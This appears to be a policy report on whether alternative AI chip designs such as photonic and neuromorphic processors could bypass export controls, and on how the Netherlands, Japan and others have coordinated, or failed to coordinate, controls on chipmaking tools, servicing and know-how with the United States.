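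Photonic chips are more likely than any other design to have escaped the controls on tools, because finer lithography hardly improves them. The light they use typically has a wavelength of 1,310 or 1,550 nm, so the channels that guide it are hundreds of nanometres wide. MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* notes that China has plenty of older machines that can make them. In June 2025, a Shanghai research centre completed a photonic chip line that can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year.

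Two photonic processors described in *Nature* in 2025 show how much the technology has advanced. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) review both in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*. They work for Lightelligence, the Shanghai company that built one of the processors.

Lightelligence's photonic processor, PACE, multiplies a 64 × 64 matrix by a vector in 3 nanoseconds, with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. A 28 nm electronic chip bonded to the photonic chip controls it. PACE solved a set of Ising problems about a hundred times as fast as commercial GPUs. In these puzzles, the solver looks for the best of thousands of possible settings of on-off switches. Each step has to wait for the one before, so a short delay matters more than a large capacity, and a little random noise helps the search. For language models, capacity matters more. If each multiplication waits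 for the last, PACE performs 64 × 64 × 2 operations every 3 nanoseconds, or 2.7 trillion a second, a tiny fraction of what an H100 does.

Envise, from the American company Lightmatter, is closer to an AI accelerator. Its 12 nm electronics control four 128 × 128 photonic cores. Without retraining, it ran the image classifier ResNet-18 with 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. It also ran BERT, a 2018 language model with at most 340 million weights, and Physics World reports that Envise played Atari games.

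The photonic processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion per watt at 16 bits. Google's 28 nm TPU of 2015 performed 1.2 trillion, although only with 8-bit whole numbers. The TPU is the more useful comparison, because a country limited to old nodes can always build ordinary digital chips on them, so an exotic design is worth building only if it beats those chips. The photonic processor also needs more area for the same work. By Physics World's figures, its four cores cover 1,400 mm², while an H100 does fifteen times as much work on 814 mm².

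Photonic chips use light to multiply extremely fast, but other steps take time and energy. Zhou and Dong (2026) explain in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* that a neural network alternates between multiplications and nonlinear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and that optics has no mature way to do the nonlinear steps. After each multiplication, the chip has to convert light into current, current into digital numbers, and later the numbers back into light. If multiplication takes 80% of a model's running time and optics does it 100 times as fast, the other 20% is unchanged, so the whole model runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 4.8 times as fast, before counting the conversions. Many photonic components also draw power to hold their settings, even when the chip is idle.

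Photonic chips also have to wait for memory. A 64 × 64 array holds 4,096 weights, so running a model with 70 billion weights would require reloading the array about 17 million times for every token, from the same kind of DRAM that a GPU uses. Laboratory systems can be much smaller. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with nine inputs and three outputs, connected to standard AI software.

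For now, light is more useful for carrying data between chips than for calculating. CSIS's *Controlling Light* describes photonics as a complement to electronics and predicts that optical links will be its most immediate use. Lightelligence's largest project is consistent with this. The company is helping to build a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai takes the lead* (2026), and the GPUs presumably still do the arithmetic. Better links could still matter a great deal to China, because Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them.

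### Chips that compute in spikes

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Each artificial neuron adds up the pulses, or spikes, that reach it and sends out its own spike when the total passes a threshold. Neurons that receive no spikes do no work, so if 2% of them are active at a given moment, the chip does roughly 2% of the work. This suits sensors and robots, where little changes from one instant to the next, but it suits today's language models poorly because they use a large part of their weights for every token. Training is also awkward because the usual method adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the result, and a small change often doesn't affect whether a neuron spikes.

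*Neuromorphic Computing* (Jung, Kalcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that Intel's Loihi 2 chip has up to a million neurons and was not for sale at the time. Intel made it on an early version of its Intel 4 process, which uses EUV. Unusual designs can therefore also benefit from new tools, and a country with access to both would combine them.

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) warns that export controls based on computing thresholds might miss neuromorphic chips entirely. The US measure, TPP, counts multiplications, and a spiking neuromorphic chip may do few of them. The thresholds can also exclude a chip for good reason. Envise scores 65.5 × 16 = 1,048, far below the original limit of 4,800, because it is slow. If a spiking chip became powerful but still scored low, controls on chipmaking tools would work better than the thresholds, provided the chip needed an advanced node.

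### What the alternatives still need

| Design | Node of the electronics | Restricted tools needed | Largest AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU, Cerebras and Groq, recent generations | 7 nm to 4 nm | EUV, or immersion DUV with heavy multi-patterning | training and running frontier models |
| Wei's stacked processor | 14 nm logic, 18 nm DRAM | tools for advanced logic and DRAM, many already in China | none shown |
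| Peking University's equation solver | 40 nm | few | none; radio signals |
| PACE (photonic) | 28 nm | few | none; optimisation puzzles |
| Envise (photonic) | 12 nm | tools for advanced logic, but not EUV | BERT, ResNet-18, Atari games |
| Loihi 2 (neuromorphic) | Intel 4 | EUV | small spiking networks |

The chip designs that need the fewest restricted tools have been used least for AI. As far as is publicly known, nobody has trained a frontier model on an analogue, photonic or neuromorphic chip. Researchers at Tsinghua University have trained neural networks using only light, on a system called Taichi-II. The South China Morning Post presented it as a possible alternative to restricted GPUs, but the work was an early step from the laboratory towards practical use.

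Several of the alternative designs need machines that join chips together. Wei's processor and LogicFolding depend on hybrid bonding, PACE and Envise attach photonic chips to electronic ones, and Liu and colleagues expect future photonic systems to use hybrid bonding too. A government that wanted its tool controls to cover these designs would therefore consider controlling bonding machines, which the United States left off its countrywide list in December 2024. The United States leads in packaging tools, but it would need allies to help control hybrid bonders because two of the most important makers are Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria.

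### Whether controls push China towards them

Controls on tools may make the alternatives more likely to succeed. Steinfeld (2025) argues in a law journal that they give the Chinese government and Chinese firms more reason to invest in domestic technology, including in directions that the United States may be unable to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a different and more common worry, that controls speed up China's progress towards making its own ordinary AI chips. To make those chips, China would still need the restricted types of scanners and etchers, at least until it could build its own. If it found a design that didn't need them, restricting those tools would not hold it back.

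There is some evidence of such a push. MERICS, a German research institute on China, says Beijing has invested in alternative materials and designs since the late 2010s, partly to get round restrictions on EUV and other equipment. TechCentral describes a 2020 plan for new chip materials as a reaction to US restrictions. In 2026 Shanghai opened a laboratory for photonic computing. Jiang, writing in the South China Morning Post, links it to both US curbs and limits on power supply. Lightelligence listed its shares in Hong Kong in April 2026.

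China also publishes heavily in these fields. *The state of global chip research*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific papers, counts about 475,000 articles on chip design and manufacturing between 2018 and 2023. Chinese authors contributed to 34% of them and American authors to 15%. Among the most cited 10% of articles, the shares were 50% and 22%. The Star's *Chinese universities are dominating global research on chips, US report says* (2025) reports that ETO's lead analyst, Zachary Arnold, said China also published the most papers on brain-inspired and optical computing.

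It is harder to show that the controls caused this. Most of the period that ETO covers came before October 2022, and ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research* attributes much of the interest to an industry-wide worry that ordinary transistors will soon stop shrinking. Europe is also building photonic production lines, even though it can buy EUV machines. Chip companies also do a lot of work in private, and most of it does not appear in published papers.

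Chinese AI developers are not acting as if a substitute for advanced chips were close. Feith, who supports the controls, points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named access to these chips as a major constraint. Wei urged China to abandon the American route but told the same audience that nothing was likely to replace semiconductors in the foreseeable future.

The controls probably matter more for which designs survive their early years. A photonic or analogue chip that is three times worse than an Nvidia GPU has no market in a country where anyone can buy the GPU. In China it competes with Huawei's Ascend chips, which are scarce and expensive, and the state may pay for it anyway. Its makers then get customers and money for a second version, as the makers of the Sunway chip did. The argument for the controls as a hedge is therefore weakest for the hardware changes that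 the controls themselves encourage, though so far those changes have done little to undermine it.

A breakthrough in 28 nm chip design would hurt a future agreement on AI more than an American lead, because the United States could copy the design, while inspectors would have far more factories to watch. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks the time left in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for such oversight is already shrinking. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips, one proposed substitute for this oversight, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

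## The 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan

Export controls on chipmaking tools fail if a buyer refused in one country can order an equivalent machine in another, even if every future AI chip needs the same tools. The United States took that risk in October 2022, when it restricted its own toolmakers before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow. Allen and Goldston, in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025), quote a US official who conceded at the time that the rules "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The two allies joined in 2023, but only in part. The third premise of the hedge argument is that the countries supplying the tools can and will withhold them, and the main evidence on it is what these two allies have agreed to and refused since then.

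### Which steps another country can supply

How much Washington can restrict alone varies from one step to the next, as 2024 data from CSET show.

| Step | US share of world sales | Largest shares elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | at most 4% | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Dry etch | 59% | Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Physical vapour deposition | 86% | China 10% |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 78% | China 7% |
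| Dry stripping of photoresist | at most 30% | Japan 35%, China 35% |

In physical and chemical vapour deposition, where China is already the second-largest supplier, the United States can do most of the restricting by itself. In etching, Japanese companies could take over much of the business that American companies give up. In lithography, the United States has almost no machines to withhold, only components such as the light sources that Cymer makes in California for ASML.

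Coating is another step that the United States cannot block alone, because Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that spread photoresist on wafers and develop it. The American company KLA leads in inspection, but ASML sells inspection machines too, and Japanese companies make electron microscopes for the same purpose.

There is some evidence that foreign companies did replace American ones. According to Taipei Times (2025), a House committee that investigated the five big toolmakers in 2025 found that ASML and Tokyo Electron had substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its rules for American firms. The first recommendation in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* is to bring Dutch and Japanese rules fully into line with US ones.

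But the American companies did not lose the Chinese market. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds that in every year from 2016 to 2024, the Chinese revenue of the three largest grew faster than their revenue elsewhere. China was buying so many tools that every large supplier could sell more, so the replacement is visible in sales to restricted fabs but not in total sales.

### From the American rules to the Dutch and Japanese ones

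The Dutch government had already been withholding EUV scanners since 2019, reportedly after American officials showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology made it more likely that a NATO country would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also noted that the United States, the Netherlands' most important security partner, had appealed emphatically. Dutch officials therefore had their own security argument for restricting exports, though it is hard to say how much they would have restricted without American pressure.

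Officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan met in Washington in January 2023 and reportedly reached an informal agreement to restrict lithography tools above certain performance thresholds. They never published the terms, so outsiders have to infer them from the national rules that followed. The Dutch trade minister told parliament of the plan on 8 March, and Japan announced its own list of restricted tools later that month.

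| Date | Government | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States | tools for advanced chip production in China |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking tool |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners; the most advanced deposition tools |
| 17 October 2023 | United States | mid-range ASML immersion scanners, for a few advanced Chinese fabs |
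| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion scanners |
| September 2024 | Japan | scanning electron microscopes; technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest type |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | measurement and inspection tools |

The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) gives the date of the first Dutch order. The translation in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents* shows that the order defines machines by their technology or performance. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) lists the model numbers.

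The NXT:1970i and 1980i, from the middle of ASML's range, were not in that order. The United States restricted them on its own authority six weeks after the order took effect. The US rule applied only to "a limited number of advanced production facilities", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024, and under US regulations ASML then had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington. This affected who would decide on exports more than whether China could buy the machines. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) calls it a technical change with no effect on the company's forecasts. *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters report reposted by XM, describes it as a way to ease tension between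 the two governments.

The Dutch government restricted the most advanced immersion scanners in September 2023 and added inspection tools in April 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres, in their American Enterprise Institute report, incorrectly date both controls to September 2024. The 2025 addition covers machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*. Leading fabs look for defects below 10 nm, so the threshold also covers machines much less capable than the best.

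Japan has kept adding items as well. In January 2025 it announced plans to control 21 more, including advanced chipmaking tools.

### What the delay was worth

Japan's rules took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules almost eleven months after. Chinese companies used the time to buy chipmaking tools. They imported $5 billion worth in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan.

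Shipments of the best immersion scanners continued even later, because the Dutch government licensed them after its order took effect. ASML told Chinese customers not to expect deliveries from the start of 2024 onward. Shortly before that date, the government partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which affected a small number of customers. Chinese buyers therefore had nearly fifteen months after the US announcement to take delivery of machines that everyone involved knew Washington wanted to block.

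China's largest purchases came after that deadline. In 2024 it bought about 90 immersion scanners, 70% of ASML's total, which Fedasiuk and Torres value at $5–7 billion, or roughly $55–80 million each. Most were from the NXT:1980 series, which the 2023 Dutch order did not cover and the American rule kept from only a few fabs. If the Dutch had issued the same order in October 2022, they would have stopped some sales of better scanners in 2023 but few of the 2024 sales. The rules' narrow coverage probably weakened the controls more than the delay did, since fabs can make 7 nm chips with the 1980 series.

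Chinese companies could not immediately use all the tools they had bought. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" their purchases. A Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" the next month. CSIS takes these remarks to mean that many machines had not yet been installed. The controls that matter for those machines are the ones on engineers and spare parts, where allied law is weakest.

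### What allied law allows

Allen and Goldston compare controls on items, end users, end uses, and services such as maintenance and technical advice.

| Country | By item | By end user | By end use | On services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes, including for China alone | Entity List | includes advanced chip production | includes help to advanced Chinese fabs |
| Netherlands and Germany | yes, for any destination | none in export law | weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | weapons of mass destruction, some military uses |
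| Japan | yes, for any destination | mainly weapons of mass destruction | weapons of mass destruction | weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | possible since 2024, not yet used for chip tools | UN sanctions | weapons of mass destruction | weapons of mass destruction |

The export control systems of all these countries grew out of agreements against the spread of weapons. The most important of these agreements for chip tools is the Wassenaar Arrangement. It can take up to three years to add an item even when no member objects, and its founding document rules out controls aimed at a particular country. The Netherlands bypassed it by using Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan used its foreign trade act of 1949. Both countries' rules apply to all destinations, except that the Dutch rules exempt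 the EU. Japan's trade minister said that Japan did not have a particular country in mind.

Dutch and Japanese officials apply their item controls less strictly than American officials do. US officials generally start from a presumption of denial for controlled sales to China. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says officials assess each application on its merits, "so this is not an export ban". Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not presume denial either.

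The former US export control official Kevin Wolf told the Senate in February 2023 that the allies' controls had three further gaps. The allies did not ban their citizens from helping advanced Chinese fabs, and they had no equivalent of the Entity List and no special controls on supplies to Chinese toolmakers. A Dutch company could therefore keep selling unlisted equipment to SMIC when its American competitor could not. To stop such sales, the Dutch government would need EU sanctions, which require the agreement of every member state.

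The allies also lack anything like the foreign direct product rule, so their own companies can avoid a control by producing abroad. In 2019, Japan began to require licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which defeated the purpose of the rule. Scanners are much harder than chemicals to produce in a new place, so the gap matters more for materials and parts than for ASML's main products.

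### Unable or unwilling

Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal powers explains only part of the difference between the allies' controls and Washington's. If it were the whole explanation, new legislation would be the remedy, and Washington could reasonably expect the allies' controls to converge with its own over time. The dates of the Dutch rules support their conclusion. The rules announced in March 2023 took effect nearly six months later, and the minister said that companies needed time to adapt. In September 2024 the government announced a new rule on a Friday and applied it the next day. The later change was easier because ASML already needed a US licence for some sales of the machines it covered, but it shows that Dutch law did not require the six-month delay.

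Case-by-case licensing can be as strict as an American ban when ministers want it to be. The Dutch government requires a licence to sell EUV scanners to China, as it does for immersion scanners. It has no special ban on EUV sales, yet China has not received one machine. Licensing also allows some control by end user, because Dutch officials consider the buyer and the destination in each application. They have no such power over equipment that isn't on their control list.

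Servicing is harder to classify. American law did not explicitly cover help to chip fabs either. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security declared that supporting advanced chip production in China "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, which brought such help under an existing legal power. Allied governments have similar wording in their own laws but do not interpret it that way. They may doubt that their courts would accept the American interpretation, but they have also not tried very hard to get a new power.

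The Dutch can already restrict some maintenance by controlling exports of spare parts, which are goods. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines and supply spare parts in China. Any such refusal must have been limited, because ASML was still maintaining machines there in 2026.

### What the Netherlands and Japan have to lose

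ASML depends less on China than it did in 2024, when China provided more than a third of its revenue. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the company expects China to provide about 20% in 2026. Demand for AI chips elsewhere has more than offset the decline. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier to €5 billion.

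The Dutch government is at least as firmly opposed to restricting sales as before, although it should by now be more willing if revenue were its main concern. In November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, the US bill that would press allies to adopt American rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the government also called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners.

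Successive Dutch ministers have accepted that the country's unique position in lithography brings responsibilities, and they have extended the controls three times since the first order was announced, each time citing Dutch security. They object to the United States claiming the authority to decide on the same exports. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Reuters as reporting that if the US bill passes, the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce the law and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

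Japan has more money at stake. China bought about half of the chipmaking equipment Japan sold in the first three quarters of 2024. Japan's trade ministry said in 2021 that it wanted the country to be "strategically essential and strategically independent" in the contest between the United States and China. Controls can help make Japan essential if they keep its technology scarce. But Japanese toolmakers fund their research from sales, and the customers they lose may turn to Chinese competitors.

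Both countries also have to consider how China might retaliate. When the Dutch moved closer to the American position, China's ambassador, Tan Jian, warned that his country "won't just swallow this". After Japan announced its additions in January 2025, China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Since 2020 China has passed at least five laws that let it apply economic pressure of its own, including a counterpart to the US Entity List and controls that apply outside its borders.

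On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their export control order, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, would need a licence. China cited national security and named no target, much as the Dutch had done. In December 2024, the same month the United States issued new chip rules, China banned exports of certain critical minerals to the United States.

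The most damaging recent case for Europe involved Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner. In 2025 the Dutch government intervened in how the company was run. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers around the world faced shortages within weeks, as Gore-Langton (2026) recalls in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. The dispute shows how quickly China can hurt European industry by withholding cheap chips made on mature nodes, but it wasn't about chipmaking tools, so it doesn't show that China would respond to a tool control in the same way. Gore-Langton warns that ending ASML's maintenance in China could disrupt chip supplies similarly, since Chinese fabs make many of the ordinary chips that other countries use.

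So far, fear of retaliation has not stopped either government from adding controls. It may have influenced their form, since Beijing has less to respond to when a rule names no country or when officials refuse a licence quietly.

### Germany, South Korea and Pax Silica

Germany matters because Carl Zeiss makes the optics in ASML's scanners. In 2024, US officials asked Berlin to stop shipments of Zeiss components to China, but Berlin was reluctant. That July, however, Germany added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national control list, and its officials told CSIS they did so to align with the American rules.

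South Korea has done less than the Netherlands and Japan. Samsung and SK Hynix committed more than $20 billion to factories in China in 2020 and 2021, and the government fears retaliation against its export-dependent economy. In August 2024 it changed its trade law so that it could adopt controls agreed by a small group of countries, but by March 2025 it had not used the new power for chip tools. The United States had by then applied its own rules to South Korean tools and memory chips without waiting for South Korea to act.

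Looser cooperation has been easier to arrange. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce reliance on China. Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands in Washington on 23 June 2026, joining members that included Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia. The Dutch had attended the launch but waited to join alongside European partners, and the European Commission signed the same day.

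Joining did not change the Dutch position on tools. Sjoerdsma had travelled to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. His government hoped that showing it was a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing limits on ASML were enough.

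## Diversion of machines, parts, servicing and know-how

A factory that cannot legally buy a chipmaking tool may still get one, or some of the capability it would provide. Another company can buy the machine and pass it on. A Chinese toolmaker can build a rival machine from imported parts. Foreign engineers can maintain and improve older machines, and staff can take away knowledge of how to build or use the tools. To the extent that this happens, it weakens the third premise of the hedge argument, that supplier countries can withhold the tools. Official records cover whole machines best and contain little about parts, servicing and know-how. Much of the trade they describe was legal.

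### Buyers that were not yet on the list

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* named two Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology in Wuxi and Jicun Semiconductor Technology in Shanghai, that had acquired American chipmaking tools for two SMIC companies in Beijing without the required licence. Both SMIC companies had been on the Entity List since December 2020. The Bureau did not state how many machines were involved, what they cost or whether SMIC owned any part of the buyers. GMC and Jicun now need a licence to buy anything American, but SMIC presumably still has the machines.

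Sales records give a better idea of how easily a new buyer can replace a restricted one. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained figures from the five big toolmakers and calculated how much of their Chinese revenue came from companies that were on a US restriction list at the time of the sale, and how much came from companies that were on one by February 2025. The difference is the revenue from companies that were restricted only after they bought.

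| Share of the toolmaker's revenue from China | Lam Research 2023 | Lam Research 2024 | Tokyo Electron 2023 | Tokyo Electron 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers already restricted | 29% | 7% | 25% | 21% |
| Buyers restricted later | 10% | 52% | 23% | 30% |

Lam's sales to companies that were later restricted rose from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion in a year. The committee suspects that these companies were taking the place of buyers already restricted, though it does not accuse Lam of breaking any law. Companies buy many machines at once when they equip a new factory, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Either way, these companies had billions of dollars' worth of tools before Washington restricted them.

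Three of them, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were among the top thirty Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. In October 2024 the committee's leaders told the Commerce Department that the three appeared to belong to a hidden network of chip factories working for Huawei, and BIS listed them that December. Huawei has invested in more than sixty Chinese chip companies since 2019, but a company's ownership does not always show its link to Huawei. The city of Shenzhen, through an investment company, owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu, as well as the toolmaker SiCarrier and another Huawei-linked fab, Pengxinwei, which BIS had listed in December 2022.

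BIS tried to speed this up in September 2025 with a rule that automatically restricted any company at least half owned by a listed one. It suspended the rule for a year that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule would not have covered the Shenzhen group, because it applies to a listed company's subsidiaries and Pengxinwei did not own SwaySure or Pengxinxu. All three had the same parent, so the rule would have covered SwaySure and Pengxinxu only if BIS had listed that parent.

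### Factories across the street

McGuire told Congress that some unlisted fabs linked to Huawei are across the street from listed ones. Nobody has publicly shown that these fabs exchange equipment or unfinished wafers, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if they did. If one fab did the steps that the other lacked the tools for, only the wafers would have to move.

A company can also use a machine to make more advanced chips than it told the seller it would. SMIC describes its new sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28 nm fabs, but McGuire believes they are working on much more advanced production. Ball (2025), a former White House adviser on AI, asserts in the testimony *Export Control Loopholes* that Chinese companies buy ASML's NXT:1980i scanners for older chips and then stockpile them or divert them to advanced lines. Ball names no factory, and the House committee says only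 that China "could be" doing this.

American officials can't easily find out whether tools in China have been diverted. In a letter of 9 February, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (2026), senior members of both parties wrote that getting the Chinese government's permission for an inspection can take weeks or months, and that Chinese security staff escort the inspectors around the site. A factory with that much warning can choose what the inspectors see. The Bucy task force distrusted buyers' promises about end use for much the same reason.

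The US government approved the sale of some of the tools in listed factories. When BIS listed SMIC, it adopted a presumption of denial only for tools "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and judged other applications case by case. The House committee saw the records of two toolmakers, which together applied 262 times between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 of the applications and refused 27. The rest were still pending, or BIS had returned them without a decision. The approvals were the result of a lenient policy rather than diversion, and the machines were probably for older nodes.

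### The Applied Materials case

The best-documented illegal shipments went through the seller's own subsidiary. Applied Materials makes ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. On 25 September 2020 BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain tools, including ion implanters. Applied requested licences but did not wait for them. Since the spring it had been planning to move some of the work to South Korea in case Washington restricted customers such as SMIC. The day after the letter, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the plan.

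Applied partly built each implanter in Gloucester, then sent the unfinished modules and nearly all the remaining parts to South Korea. Its subsidiary there finished and tested the equipment, with help from a contractor, and shipped it to SMIC. Applied's trade compliance staff reasoned that this work "substantially transformed" the machines, so they were no longer American. But that test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export rules. Some modules were only stored in South Korea before going on to China.

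The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, and two further attempts, worth $126 million in total, in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million. The law firm Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) dates the settlement to 11 February and describes the penalty as twice the value of the goods, which is the most the law allows, and the second-highest BIS has ever imposed. BIS said the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work for the company.

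BIS accepted that Applied had misunderstood the law, but the company also had a strong reason to prefer its interpretation. Foreign competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver at once, and Applied expected to lose more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. The maximum fine equaled about three months of that loss. The settlement also includes a stronger deterrent, which is that for three years BIS can bar Applied from exporting if it fails to pay or to complete two compliance audits. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad at the time of the shipments.

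The penalty came too late to affect what SMIC could build, because SMIC had received the machines more than three and a half years before the settlement. While pressing for delivery, SMIC's leaders had told Applied that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of the Beijing fabs.

Even so, the known illegal trade is small compared with the legal trade. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were under US restrictions at the time, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, and the three American toolmakers together sold $0.79 billion. Applied's 54 shipments, spread over fifteen months, were worth 2.4% of the 2024 total. Other illegal shipments may have gone undetected, but they would have to be very large to matter as much as the legal sales.

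### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Toolmakers buy many of their components, often half or more, according to the House committee. If a Chinese toolmaker can import the ones that are difficult to make, it can compete with foreign toolmakers without learning to make every component itself.

The ban on selling American components to most Chinese toolmakers does not stop them from buying Japanese and European ones. According to McGuire, the United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of the systems that go into these machines, and engineers often design a tool to accept competing suppliers' versions. A Chinese company that loses its American supplier can therefore often turn to a Japanese one.

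The February 2026 letter gives the electrostatic chuck as an example of a part that Chinese toolmakers get from American and allied suppliers. The chuck is a plate that uses electric charge to hold a wafer still during processing. The lawmakers named no seller, buyer or quantity, so the public evidence on parts is much weaker than the evidence on whole machines. Ball says that American and allied firms may also sell China some components of EUV machines, but he doesn't specify which ones.

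Other parts are as hard to replace as the machines themselves. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business without them. The House committee found that Chinese toolmakers have been trying new and less efficient designs because they lack optics of that quality. Component controls are therefore likely to work well for optics but badly for parts that several countries make.

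The foreign direct product rule may also be less useful for parts than for machines. It can cover practically any complete machine because of the chips inside, but it might not cover a foreign lens or ceramic plate with no electronics or American content.

### Servicing and upgrades

The American ban on servicing advanced Chinese fabs does not bind Dutch and Japanese companies, and McGuire reports that allied firms still had staff at SMIC and Huawei facilities in late 2025.

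The most specific record concerns ASML, which applied several times in 2023 and 2024 for US licences to send goods to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had not approved any of the applications that the House committee saw. But ASML needed those licences only for goods covered by American rules, and could generally supply the same customers from the Netherlands without a US licence. The committee concludes that ASML did its best to maintain the equipment of Huawei's leading fabs. The applications support the narrower conclusion that ASML wanted to supply these customers and asked permission where it had to, but they don't show what work its engineers carried out.

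Engineers can also improve a machine after delivery. The lawmakers' letter cites *Financial Times* reporting that China has been upgrading imported tools, probably beyond the export thresholds. If that is right, limiting a scanner's performance at the time of export is not enough, and governments would also have to control the parts and software used to upgrade it.

### Know-how in people and files

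Know-how is harder to stop at a border than machines, parts or servicing. The clearest recent court case did not involve China. On 27 April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced a former TSMC engineer to ten years in prison, Taipei Times reported. He had moved to the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, and from mid-2023 to the first half of 2025 he obtained trade secrets about TSMC's 2 nm process from former colleagues. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron used them to improve its etching machines and win orders for that process. Three TSMC employees received sentences of two to six years. The court fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million ($4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years, and the ruling could be appealed.

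Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL* that TEL denies any confidential data leaked. TEL presumably means that none reached third parties, since investigators had found TSMC's technology in TEL's cloud storage.

The case illustrates how such secrets leak and why they are valuable to a toolmaker. An etching machine's value depends on its results on a real production line, which Tokyo Electron could learn only from TSMC. A Chinese toolmaker would have even more to gain. TSMC discovered the theft itself after noticing irregularities, and it investigated before going to the authorities. Export licensing played no part, because the stolen files never had to pass through customs.

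### Smuggling a scanner and smuggling a chip

Matheny argued in 2019 that tools should be controlled because they are too large and fragile to smuggle unnoticed. Lithography machines are also few enough that a government could keep a file on each one. ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about 14,000 for every one of those machines. The owner of an EUV machine also needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it, whereas an AI chip fits in a suitcase and needs no on-site service from Nvidia.

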